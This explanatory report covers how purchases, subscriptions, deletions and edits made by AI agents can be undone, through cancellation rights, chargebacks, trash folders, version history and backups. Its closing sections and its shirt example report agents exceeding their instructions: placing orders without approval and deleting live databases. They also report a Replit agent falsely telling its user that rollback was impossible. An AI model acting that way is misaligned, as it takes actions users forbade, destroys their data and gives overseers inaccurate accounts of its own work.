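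The rule covers cancellations but not corrections, so an airline may charge for changing the date or fixing a misspelled name. The U.S. Department of Transportation suggests that it may be cheaper to get a refund and book again, but warns that prices can change quickly. Suppose an agent books a $300 flight for the wrong day, when a ticket for the right day costs $310. By the time the passenger notices that evening, the right flight costs $370. The airline refunds the $300, but the passenger pays $60 more for the right flight than it cost when the agent booked.

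Two tickets for the same flight at the same fare can also have different cancellation periods, depending on where the AI agent buys them. The requirement doesn't apply to tickets from online travel agencies or other third-party agents, though these sellers may offer something similar. If an AI agent fills in the airline's own booking page, the rule presumably applies because the ticket comes straight from the airline, but regulators wrote the rule in 2011 and are unlikely to have had such software in mind.

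A 24-hour cancellation period is also much less useful than a 14-day one to someone who supervises an agent only occasionally. Someone who reviews the agent's actions once a week has only a 1 in 7 chance of catching a booking in time.

The department is stricter about airlines' own mistakes. An airline that sells a first-class ticket to Dubai for $1 because of a computer error may cancel the booking, but it must refund the ticket and reimburse reasonable expenses the passenger took on relying on the booking, such as a non-refundable hotel. A passenger who cancels within 24 hours gets back the fare but not the cost of a hotel. The rule for airline errors comes much closer to practical reversibility because it also covers costs that followed from the booking.

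| Rule | What it covers | Time to cancel | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU right of withdrawal | Most distance purchases by a consumer from a trader | 14 days, counted from delivery for goods | Dated bookings, custom goods, passenger transport |
| UK regulations of 2013 | Much the same purchases | 14 days | Much the same, and no required withdrawal function |
| FTC Cooling-Off Rule | Certain sales at home or at temporary locations | Three business days | Sales made entirely online |
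| US rule on air tickets | Tickets bought from an airline a week or more before departure | At least 24 hours, as a hold or a refund | Tickets from travel agencies, free corrections |

### How often buyers use these rights

A right to cancel undoes a mistaken purchase only if the buyer uses it in time, and American evidence suggests that buyers rarely do. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of businesses that had to give their customers three days to cancel, and finds that few customers did so. Only five of the businesses reported losing more than 10% of their customers this way, according to *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2014).

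Earlier studies that Sovern reviews also found that consumers rarely used cooling-off periods. A 1969 study of Connecticut's one-day cooling-off period found only seven dealers whose customers had used it, and only two of those dealers reported more than three cancellations. A 1981 survey for the FTC covered more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something from a door-to-door seller, at a sales party or at work. None reported using the FTC's cooling-off period, although 8.3% said they were "not at all satisfied" with their purchases.

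Figures from Michigan, which had a cooling-off law before the FTC did, weaken the explanation that the numbers are low simply because most buyers were happy with what they bought. Of 68 people who complained to the state's consumer council about door-to-door sales, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. This probably overstates the problem, since people who cancelled successfully had little reason to complain, but it shows that dissatisfied buyers often miss the deadline. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one limitation of these rights is that consumers don't realize they want to cancel until it is too late.

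How buyers learn about the right also seems to matter. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right in person. Sovern recommends requiring sellers to do both. The survey cannot show that telling buyers in person caused the difference, because sellers who do so voluntarily may differ in other ways, such as in what they sell. An agent could easily do something similar. When the shoes arrive, it could tell its user that the shoes can be returned until the 16th and that this will cost €8, which most people would find more useful than a paragraph in an order confirmation.

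These studies are about face-to-face sales under short American deadlines, in which the buyer often had to mail a form. Returning shoes to an online store is much more familiar, so the percentages should not be applied to the EU's 14-day period. Noticing too late is still a problem there, and delegation may make it worse, because someone who buys from a salesman knows about the purchase immediately, while the user of an agent may not find out until the parcel or the card statement arrives.

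Businesses fiercely opposed cooling-off periods in the 1960s and 1970s, but more than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's survey question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern concluded that the periods may not do much good but may not cost much either. The limited benefit and the low cost are connected, because a right that hardly anyone uses is bound to cost little. If agents began to track deadlines and return goods for their users, buyers would benefit more and sellers would have more returns to handle.

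### When software places the order

Under EU consumer law, buyers can withdraw from a purchase without giving a reason, so a consumer whose agent ordered the wrong shoes can cancel on the same terms as one who clicked the wrong size. Nothing in the EU directive excludes orders placed through software.

Some steps in an online order are designed for a person reading the screen, which is a problem when an agent places the order. The directive requires an order button with words such as "order with obligation to pay", so that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the cost. If the seller omits this, the order does not bind the consumer. When buying a download, the consumer likewise gives express consent and acknowledges that the right of withdrawal will end. An agent can click through these steps in a second. If its clicks count as the user's own, the user gives up the right of withdrawal without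 seeing the warning.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes improvements to European law, generally treats automated decisions as legally valid. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to the system's operator and hold that it should not lose its legal effect solely because a machine made it. This protects sellers, who could otherwise never be sure that an automated order was binding.

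A later set of model rules allows exceptions. In *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), the institute announced that its members had adopted the rules on 15 April 2025. The rules cover AI applications that help consumers make contracts, and treat such an assistant as the consumer's tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility for what the assistant does. According to the institute's summary of a discussion, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the limit applies if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, for example by malfunctioning or overstepping its task. In the same discussion, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The trader cannot know what the consumer told the assistant to do.

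These proposals are not law. The institute is drafting contract terms on the same subject with the UN's trade law commission, in a project that runs until March 2027, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. For now, a consumer who wants to get out of an order placed by an assistant has to rely on national contract law or on the terms of the seller or the assistant's supplier.

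The United States has had a rule on errors in automated transactions for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, confirms that software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly tell the other party about the error, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have used it or benefited from it. A typical case would be someone who types 100 instead of 10 on an order page with no confirmation step.

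This rule is poorly suited to mistakes by AI agents. It covers errors "made by the individual", and if the buyer's own software orders the wrong quantity, a court might well decide that the individual made no error. Most online stores also show an order summary before the final click. This gives the buyer an opportunity to correct the error, so section 10 no longer applies, even if only the program that made the mistake read the summary. The buyer can then rely only on the general law of mistake and the terms of the contract.

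An EU consumer can withdraw from the purchase of the €120 shoes without raising these questions, but for the €120 hotel night they may be the only hope of getting any money back. Suppose Article 22 were law, and a user asked an assistant to book a room for a conference. If the assistant booked the dates of last year's conference, the user could plausibly argue that nobody would expect this. If it booked the right dates but chose a non-refundable rate to save €20, and the user then fell ill, the argument would be much weaker, because many people want such a program to look for a low price. If the user won in the first case and the hotel could not fill the room, the hotel would have to bear the €120 loss itself or try to recover it from the company that supplied the assistant.

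## Refunds, return fees and chargebacks

A buyer who has no right of withdrawal, or has missed the deadline, can still ask the seller for a refund. If the seller agrees, it usually does so on terms it wrote itself, and the refund often costs the buyer something. If the seller refuses, the buyer can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. A chargeback can return the full price, but only on certain grounds, which may not include a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

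### What a voluntary refund costs

Stores that accept returns set their own return window. The Korea Daily's *online shopping free returns* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, gives an average of 37 days, down from 39 two years earlier, based on figures from Loop Returns, a returns platform. This average is far longer than the EU's 14 days, but Home Depot allows as little as 7 days for some seasonal items, and a store can exclude an item from returns by selling it as final.

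Two charges commonly reduce the refund. A restocking fee is a percentage of the price that the seller keeps for inspecting the item and putting it back on sale. The seller may also deduct the cost of a prepaid return label. Lane Bryant, a clothing chain, charges $7.95 for a label, and Zara, H&M, Uniqlo and T.J. Maxx charge between $4.95 and $11.99. Restocking fees can be much larger. NTD's *Major Retailers Charging Shoppers Return Fees of up to $45* quotes Walmart's warning that some of its marketplace sellers charge up to 20%.

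Suppose an agent buys a $400 item from a seller that charges a 15% restocking fee and $12 for the label. Returning it costs the buyer:

0.15 × 400 + 12 = 72

The buyer gets $328 back, losing 18% of the price. On the same terms, returning a $40 item costs $6 plus $12 for the label, or 45% of the price, because the label costs the same whatever the item's price. An agent that buys ten such items from ten sellers also spends $400, but returning them all costs $180. A spending limit for each order would allow all ten purchases and might block the single $400 order, which costs much less to undo.

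Some sellers refund store credit instead of cash. If the buyer of the $400 item gets $328 in credit and would have shopped there anyway, the loss is still about $72. If they find only $100 worth of things they want there, they lose $300.

Refunds also take time. Home Depot tells customers that a refund can take up to 17 business days to appear, or about 23 calendar days. A buyer who carries the $400 on a credit card at 24% a year pays about $6 in interest over that period. If the agent has already ordered the right item at the same price, the buyer has $800 tied up until the refund arrives. Warehouse processing causes part of the delay. About half of the retailers in the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) take 6 to 10 days to restock a returned item, and 40% have had to put outgoing orders ahead of returns.

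An agent can request the return and download the label, but a person still has to find a box, pack the item and drop it off. In the federation's survey, 25% of merchants let shoppers hand items to a carrier without a box or label, up from 17% a year earlier, and 43% accept online purchases back in their shops.

#### How many retailers charge

The National Retail Federation, the US retail trade association, reports that 72% of merchants surveyed had started charging for at least one return option in the past 12 months, compared with 66% in 2024. Taken literally, this means that many merchants started charging in both years, presumably because some added a fee to another return method. Loop Returns' figure is easier to interpret. The company reports that 68% of retailers charge for at least some returns, up from 43% five years ago.

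These figures do not show how often buyers pay a return fee. The federation's press release, *Consumers Expected to Return Nearly $850 Billion in Merchandise in 2025* (2025), states that the merchant survey covered 358 professionals at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it leaves out small shops. A merchant that charges for mailed returns may also accept them free at the counter, and 51% of merchants reported that return fees had led more shoppers to switch to a free method. An agent can therefore reduce the loss by checking for a free method before it buys, particularly if the user lives near a shop.

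When a return is free for the buyer, the retailer still pays for it. Optoro, a company that manages returns, estimates that processing a returned item costs 27% of its retail price on average, according to The Korea Daily. At that rate, the $400 item would cost $108 to process, and the $60 restocking fee would cover just over half of that. Retailers also have to discount many returned items that are in good condition, or sell them to liquidators. Amazon has begun warning the small number of shoppers who return items ten times as often as average, so an agent that routinely orders three sizes and sends two back could eventually get its user a warning.

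### Subscriptions that are hard to leave

An unwanted subscription keeps costing money until somebody cancels it. At $14.99 a month, one that goes unnoticed for five months costs $74.95, slightly more than it costs to return the $400 item. The seller can increase the loss by making the subscription hard to cancel.

The best-documented case is Amazon Prime, Amazon's paid membership program. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), the FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and built a cancellation process mainly to stop them from cancelling. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), Judge John Chun, who heard the case, was concerned that customers could join with one click but needed six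 clicks and four screens to cancel. Amazon offered them alternatives to cancelling along the way.

No court decided whether this was unlawful. According to Courthouse News, Chun ruled in September 2025 that the federal law on online subscriptions applied to Prime. The law requires a "simple" cancellation process, but Chun left open whether Prime's qualified because the evidence conflicted. Amazon settled on the second day of the trial, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement* reports that Amazon did not admit wrongdoing and maintained that it and its executives "have always followed the law".

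According to the FTC, the $2.5 billion settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million consumers. Amazon also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms at sign-up, and let customers cancel easily by the same method they used to join. Amazon said it had already made these changes, some of them years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

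As these refunds show, a later remedy may restore little of such a loss. Divided equally, $1.5 billion comes to about $43 for each of the 35 million people, or less than three months of Prime at $14.99. Amazon's first payments were capped at $51. According to the FTC, a revised order raised the cap to $200, Amazon had paid out over $845 million by September 2026, and payments will continue through April 2027. Someone who unknowingly paid $14.99 a month for two years spent $359.76, so even the higher cap leaves them at least $159.76 short. The order covers sign-ups as far back as June 2019, so some people will have waited more than seven years. It excludes anyone who used more than 20 Prime benefits in a 12-month period, presumably because heavy use suggests they wanted the membership.

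Agents could make this problem better or worse. Software can get through six clicks and four screens without much trouble, provided it does not accept one of the offers on the way. But an agent may sign its user up by mistake. Chun found it plausible that a reasonable consumer who clicked "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" might not know they were agreeing to a renewing subscription. An agent told to get a parcel quickly could easily click the same button without its user ever seeing the page.

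### How a chargeback works

In the United States, credit card disputes come under the Fair Credit Billing Act and Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements it. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own dispute rules, which banks and merchants also follow. A typical dispute goes through five steps.

1. The buyer establishes a ground for the dispute, such as a charge they did not authorize, a wrong amount, a missing refund, or goods that never came. For goods that did not arrive as agreed, the buyer does not have to contact the merchant first, according to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. It is usually worth doing anyway, because a willing seller can refund the money sooner.
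2. The buyer sends the bank a written notice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the bank must receive it within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. The notice has to identify the buyer and the account and, as far as possible, give the date, amount and reason. The networks' own deadlines are often longer, commonly around 120 days.
3. The bank acknowledges the notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the matter. It then has two complete billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, to correct the account or explain why it will not, as PolicyRisk summarizes the statute.
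4. The bank passes the dispute through the card network to the merchant's bank, which generally takes the money back from the merchant. The merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as the order record, proof of delivery, its return policy and any messages from the buyer.
5. The buyer's bank weighs the evidence and decides. If the two banks still disagree, the network can make a final ruling.

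If a buyer's statement for a March purchase goes out on March 31, the dispute notice must reach the bank by May 30. If the notice arrives on April 10 and billing cycles follow the calendar months, the bank has until June 30 to resolve the dispute. A buyer who reviews an agent's purchases once a week has plenty of time to start a dispute, but may wait nearly three months for the result.

The buyer does not have to pay the disputed amount while the bank investigates. The bank cannot charge for handling the dispute if there was an error. The rule is less strict when there was no error, but the CFPB cautions banks that charging could discourage people from reporting errors in good faith. A buyer who loses the dispute owes the amount and possibly interest on it. Some merchants also close the accounts of customers who dispute charges.

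The merchant usually pays its bank a fee for each dispute, and card networks can penalize a merchant with too many disputes. Suppose the buyer of the $400 item successfully disputes the charge instead of returning the item, and the merchant's bank charges $20. The buyer loses nothing, whereas a return would have cost them $72. The merchant loses the $400 and the $20, and may not get the item back. An agent that chose the cheapest way for its user to undo a purchase would prefer a dispute to a return, even if the merchant had done nothing wrong.

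### Unauthorized payments and disputes over goods

US law distinguishes payments that the cardholder never authorized from purchases that went wrong. Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The procedure for disputing billing errors covers unauthorized charges, and also goods that the buyer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* gives the example of a buyer who refuses delivery because the goods do not comply with the contract. Marqeta, a card processor, lists a wrong item, a wrong quantity and a wrong address as billing errors, but not complaints about quality. For quality complaints, a separate rule lets the buyer raise against the bank the claims they have against the seller. The buyer must first try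 to settle with the seller, and the rule covers only what the buyer still owes on the purchase.

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which is narrower. The Regulation E errors listed in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* include unauthorized and incorrect transfers but not goods that fail to arrive. The money has also already left the account. The bank may have to restore it provisionally during a long investigation, but a customer who reports the error by telephone can lose this benefit if the bank asks for written confirmation and the customer does not provide it within ten business days, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures*.

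| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger used the card | Billing error, with liability of at most $50 | Covered, but liability grows if the customer reports it late |
| The seller sent nothing, or the wrong item | Billing error | No right under Regulation E, though network rules may help |
| The item is of poor quality | Possible claim against the bank on what the buyer still owes | No right under Regulation E, though network rules may help |
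| The seller sent exactly what the buyer's agent wrongly ordered | Probably no right | Probably no right |

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that Aaron Painter, the head of the identity verification company Nametag, recommends giving an agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. This caps the total loss, but a debit card on that account gives the user weaker rights than a credit card would if a seller fails to deliver. A credit card with a low limit would cap the loss and keep the stronger rights.

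### When an authorized agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a user allows an agent to buy a printer, and it orders a model that doesn't work with their computer. The seller promptly ships it. The user's best argument that the charge was unauthorized is that they never wanted this printer. However, an older text of the credit card rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. § 226.13 Billing error resolution*, excludes charges by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Actual authority is the permission the user gave. Apparent authority exists if the user's conduct reasonably leads the seller to believe the user gave permission. Under the CFPB's commentary, state or other applicable law determines whether someone has authority.

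These terms come from the law on people who act for others, and a court might instead treat software as a tool and the order as the user's own. Either way, the printer order was probably authorized. The seller also delivered what it had agreed to, so the user has no obvious dispute over the goods. Kiplinger compares an agent to a person who has borrowed the cardholder's credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorized. Painter calls this "the new refund trap". His diagnosis calls for some caution because Nametag sells a remedy for weak verification, but the legal definition supports the same conclusion.

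The user has a better argument if they told the agent not to buy anything. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, much as OpenAI's Operator once placed a grocery order without approval. The agent had no actual authority to buy, but the user may have connected it to their store account weeks earlier. The store sees a valid login and a saved card, but not the instruction, which stays with the company that provides the agent. A court could decide that the user gave the agent apparent authority by connecting the account, or that permission to search did not include permission to pay.

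If a thief takes over the account or tricks the agent into buying something for them, the case looks more like ordinary card fraud. The cardholder then has a stronger claim but may struggle to prove that a thief, rather than the agent's poor judgment, caused the purchase.

#### Who should bear the loss

Consumers can reasonably object to paying for a mistake they did not make and could not see. A user cannot inspect why an AI agent misread a clear instruction, and the company that built it is much better able to prevent such errors. The seller may also have contributed. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, gives the example of an agent booking a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

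Sellers can answer that they shipped what the order specified and never saw the user's instructions. If every regretted purchase by an agent counted as unauthorized, a seller could lose both the item and the payment because of a conversation between the user and another company's software. Buyers could also blame an agent for a purchase they had changed their minds about. Sellers would probably respond by raising prices or refusing orders from agents.

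Both objections are sound, which suggests that the agent's provider should often bear the loss. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) proposes deciding in advance who is responsible, for example by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. By that test, the provider should pay when the agent ignores "do not buy", and the seller should pay when it hides a condition that makes the purchase nonrefundable. A user who asks only for "a printer" should probably bear the cost of getting one they dislike. The card industry set a precedent when it introduced chip cards. It made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade.

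Wagman points out that no rule yet decides among these parties. The terms of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card dispute rights, but those rights were not designed for orders that an agent got wrong. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require the agents it covers to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the US standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the store and the payment service.

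Better records would make the shirt case easier to settle than the printer case. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed digital mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. A mandate that allowed only a search would be strong evidence that the user did not authorize the shirt purchase. But Wagman observes that a signature cannot prove that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly, and a mandate to buy a printer for under $200 would confirm that the user authorized the purchase of the incompatible one.

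Asking the user to approve a purchase can also weaken their claim. ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase. If the confirmation screen names the printer and the user taps "approve" without reading, the record shows that they agreed to that exact model. Approval gives them a chance to stop the order, but if they miss the mistake, their only remedy may be to return the printer and pay the fees.

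## Deletions and edits: trash folders, version history and backups

Undoing a deletion is usually much easier than undoing a purchase, because the service often still has the data and there is no seller to persuade or return postage to pay. The owner of the repair shop, whose agent cleared old files off the shared drive, can probably get them back with a few clicks. But the files may have changed or been needed in the meantime, and some ways of deleting a file skip the trash folder.

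### How a trash folder works

A trash folder postpones deletion. When a user deletes a file, the service marks it as deleted and hides it from the normal view, but keeps the data. Restoring the file removes the mark. If nobody restores it within a set time, the service purges it, permanently erasing the data. Emptying the trash purges everything in it immediately.

Gmail keeps deleted messages for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Google Drive does the same for deleted files. iCloud Drive also keeps them for 30 days, according to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files within an organization, keeps deleted items for 93 days, according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*.

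| Service | Time in the trash | What may still work after a purge |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 30 days | In a work account, an administrator can restore most messages for another 25 days |
| Google Drive | 30 days | Recovery is sometimes possible |
| iCloud Drive | 30 days | Nothing on iCloud.com |
| SharePoint | 93 days | Microsoft can restore a whole site from backup for another 14 days |

Someone who reviews an agent's work once a week has at least four chances to rescue a file within 30 days. This is far better than the chance of catching an email in time, but retention periods are upper limits. Google notes that files in Google Drive's trash still take up storage, so an agent told to free up space won't free any by moving files there. The obvious next step is to empty the trash, which removes the option to restore the files from it.

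When someone empties a SharePoint site's recycle bin, the items move to a second bin that only an owner or administrator can open, where they stay for the rest of the 93-day retention period. If the second bin exceeds its size limit, SharePoint purges the oldest items. A very large cleanup by an agent could therefore permanently remove something that a colleague deleted last month and still hoped to recover.

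Whether a deleted file goes to the trash may also depend on how the agent reaches the service. Programs often send commands through an API, an interface for software, instead of using a web page. Microsoft explains that a program can tell SharePoint either to "recycle" a file or to "delete" it. Recycling sends the file to the bin, as the delete button in a browser does. Deleting through the API purges it at once, leaving only the 14 days of whole-site backups. The same instruction could therefore leave a user 93 days to recover a file from the bin if the agent uses a browser, but no time if it uses the API's delete command.

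### What restoring a file leaves out

If the owner of a Google Drive file moves it to the trash, people with access can still open it until the owner permanently deletes it. This helps a colleague who still needs the file, but trashing a confidential document does not stop those people from reading it. In iCloud Drive, the owner's deletion removes a shared file from everyone's devices, according to Apple's *Delete shared files or folders in iCloud Drive on iCloud.com*. The owner can recover the file, but the others have to manage without it until then, and it is worth checking afterwards that they can open it again.

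Apple's rules for people who don't own a shared folder are less intuitive. Someone with editing rights who deletes one file in the folder deletes it for everybody, but deleting the whole folder removes it only from their own devices. They can get the folder back by opening the original link, unless the owner has stopped sharing it. An agent working in a colleague's account could therefore do more damage by deleting a few files to tidy up than by deleting the folder.

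A restored SharePoint file comes back with all its earlier versions. Recovering a file from Microsoft's backups is much clumsier, because Microsoft restores only the entire site, and only to a new web address. Links that people have saved or emailed still point to the old address.

Restoring a deleted file can also leave two versions to reconcile. If a colleague at the shop has already rebuilt a missing price list, someone has to compare it with the restored one, because the rebuilt list may be more accurate.

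### Bulk changes that have no trash folder

A trash folder keeps deleted items but usually doesn't record how the user had organized them, so relabeling a mailbox can be harder to undo than deleting messages from it.

Suppose the shop owner has 300 emails labeled "Warranty claims" and 200 labeled "Returns". An agent asked to simplify the mailbox gives all 500 the label "Suppliers" and removes the old labels. It has not deleted a single message. Gmail will let the owner create the two labels again and apply them, but nothing in the mailbox now shows which messages belonged to which group. If the owner needs five seconds to look at each message and decide, sorting them takes about 42 minutes:

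500 × 5 = 2,500 seconds

If the agent had deleted the 500 messages instead, they would at least be together in the trash, and the owner could move them all back at once. An administrator cannot help much with the labels either. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, the tool that restores purged messages does not restore deleted labels, their nesting, or deleted drafts.

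An edit that gives different records the same value erases the differences between them. An agent that sets every customer's status to "active" can easily change the statuses again, but it can't tell which customers were inactive before. Each change looks trivial and has an obvious opposite. Saving a list of the old values first would make the edit easy to undo, but a bulk edit often doesn't create one, unlike a delete button, which automatically creates a trash entry.

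### Restoring a file that someone has since edited

A version history stores earlier copies of a file, so it can undo edits as well as deletions. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone restores an earlier copy after another person has changed the file. In each test, they saved a copy of a text file, made an edit on the agent's behalf and then tried to undo it. In some tests, a second writer changed the file before the undo.

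One comparison covered three methods of undoing an agent's edit to a file. The simplest restores the whole copy saved before the edit. A more cautious version does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to undo only the agent's changes.

| After the agent's edit | Whole saved copy | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
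|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases their work | Does nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps their work |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases their work | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Waghmare and Sufi ran each combination on four versions of the file, with different character sets and line endings, and all four gave the same result. They also tested cases where the system could not save a copy before an edit, and in those cases the edit never went ahead.

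When a method does nothing, the agent's mistake stays in the file and a person has to correct it. That is better than losing the later work, because the person can see both edits and choose between them. Restoring a whole copy does less damage in many shared documents because the history keeps the replaced version. A colleague whose paragraph has disappeared can copy it back from there if they notice it is gone.

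The second writer always finished before the undo began, so the tests do not cover two people typing at the same time. Waghmare and Sufi also made up the files and chose the situations to probe particular weaknesses. The results therefore do not show how often restoring a saved copy destroys work in real offices.

### Undoing changes in Git and in a database

Software developers have better tools for undoing edits than most people do, but these also sometimes fail. Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools that let agents work with Git, a program that records versions of software, and SQLite, a small database program. They tried 16 situations with two sample texts each, and got the same results when they repeated all the tests.

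Git saves changes in units called commits. The documented way to undo the latest commit is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back one step without changing the files. This worked for ordinary commits but failed in both tests where the commit completed a merge, which joins two lines of work. The files were intact, but Git had lost its record that a merge was pending. This is easy to miss because all the text is there. If the developer then commits again, Git records an ordinary change with no link to the second line of work, and a later merge may bring up the same differences again.

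A colleague's later commit caused a more obvious problem. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this in both tests, but someone else then had to undo the agent's commit.

Git lets developers select some of their changes for the next commit. When an agent cleared such a selection and then added the file again, Git selected the file's current contents instead of the version the developer had chosen. No edits were lost, but the developer's selection was.

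In one of the database tests, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. To undo this, deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also erased the new row. An automatic check comparing the database with its starting state would have reported success. Without the extra row, deleting a new table worked well, although a table that numbered its rows automatically left behind an empty internal table, which few users would ever notice.

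Changes to existing rows were harder to reverse. The tool saved each change before it reported back, so the database's rollback command could no longer cancel it. Waghmare and Sufi could still undo the change if they had kept the old value. Their procedure left other rows alone and restored the old value only if the row had not changed again, so it did not overwrite a colleague's later correction.

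### Drafts in a closed browser tab

An agent working in a browser can destroy a user's work without pressing a delete button, for example by closing a tab that contains a half-written application. Browsers can reopen closed tabs, but Waghmare and Sufi found that the typed text does not always return with the page.

Researchers tried two drafts in several kinds of form, using Firefox, Safari and Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. Some forms saved the text on the computer after every edit, one saved only the first edit, and others kept no lasting copy.

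| Draft | Reopened tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopened tab in Safari | Page opened afresh in any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, not saved | All of it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plain text, saved after every edit | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| Plain text, only the first edit saved | All of it | The first edit | The first edit |
| Rich text, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

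No browser recovered rich text (text with formatting, such as bold type or links), and people often write their longer drafts in rich-text editors. Restarting Chromium or Firefox also lost unsaved plain text. Starting either browser with a separate user profile lost even the text that the page had been saving, because the new profile had no access to the old one's storage. An agent that runs its browser in a temporary profile may therefore leave its user with no draft.

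The differences between browsers may come partly from the test setup, because Waghmare and Sufi controlled Chromium and Firefox through software with no visible window but operated Safari on an ordinary desktop. They also did not test websites that save drafts on their own servers, as many email services do. An agent would be reckless to assume that "reopen tab" will restore a draft without knowing how the page stores its text. Leaving the tab open has almost no downside, and it preserved the draft in every case they measured in Chromium and Firefox.

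### Backups that fail or turn out to be missing something

A backup is a separate copy to use when the trash folder and version history have failed. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere. The program director blamed a failed backup system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Prada (2026) reports in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that the raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the season, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027.

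Early reports relied on unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent with access to the server. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 denied this and attributed the loss to human error. The cause makes little difference to the value of the backup. Anyone who asked beforehand would probably have been told that deletions on that server were reversible, but a backup that nobody has tried to restore provides only nominal reversibility.

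The backup schedule also limits what can be restored. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. If an agent damages some customer records and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup still available dates from after the damage. The newest good weekly backup could be up to 17 days old, and restoring it would remove all legitimate work done since. Railway also offers recovery to any chosen moment, which can preserve work done before the mistake but not after it. Restoring an ordinary backup also removes any newer backups.

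Data labeled "backed up" may be only partly recoverable. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups saved only some of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The Russian title quotes the model's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

### When the undo works after all

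An agent can also be wrong when it says that data is gone. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although he had told it to make no changes (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (AI Incident Database, 2025), a copy of a report by The Register.

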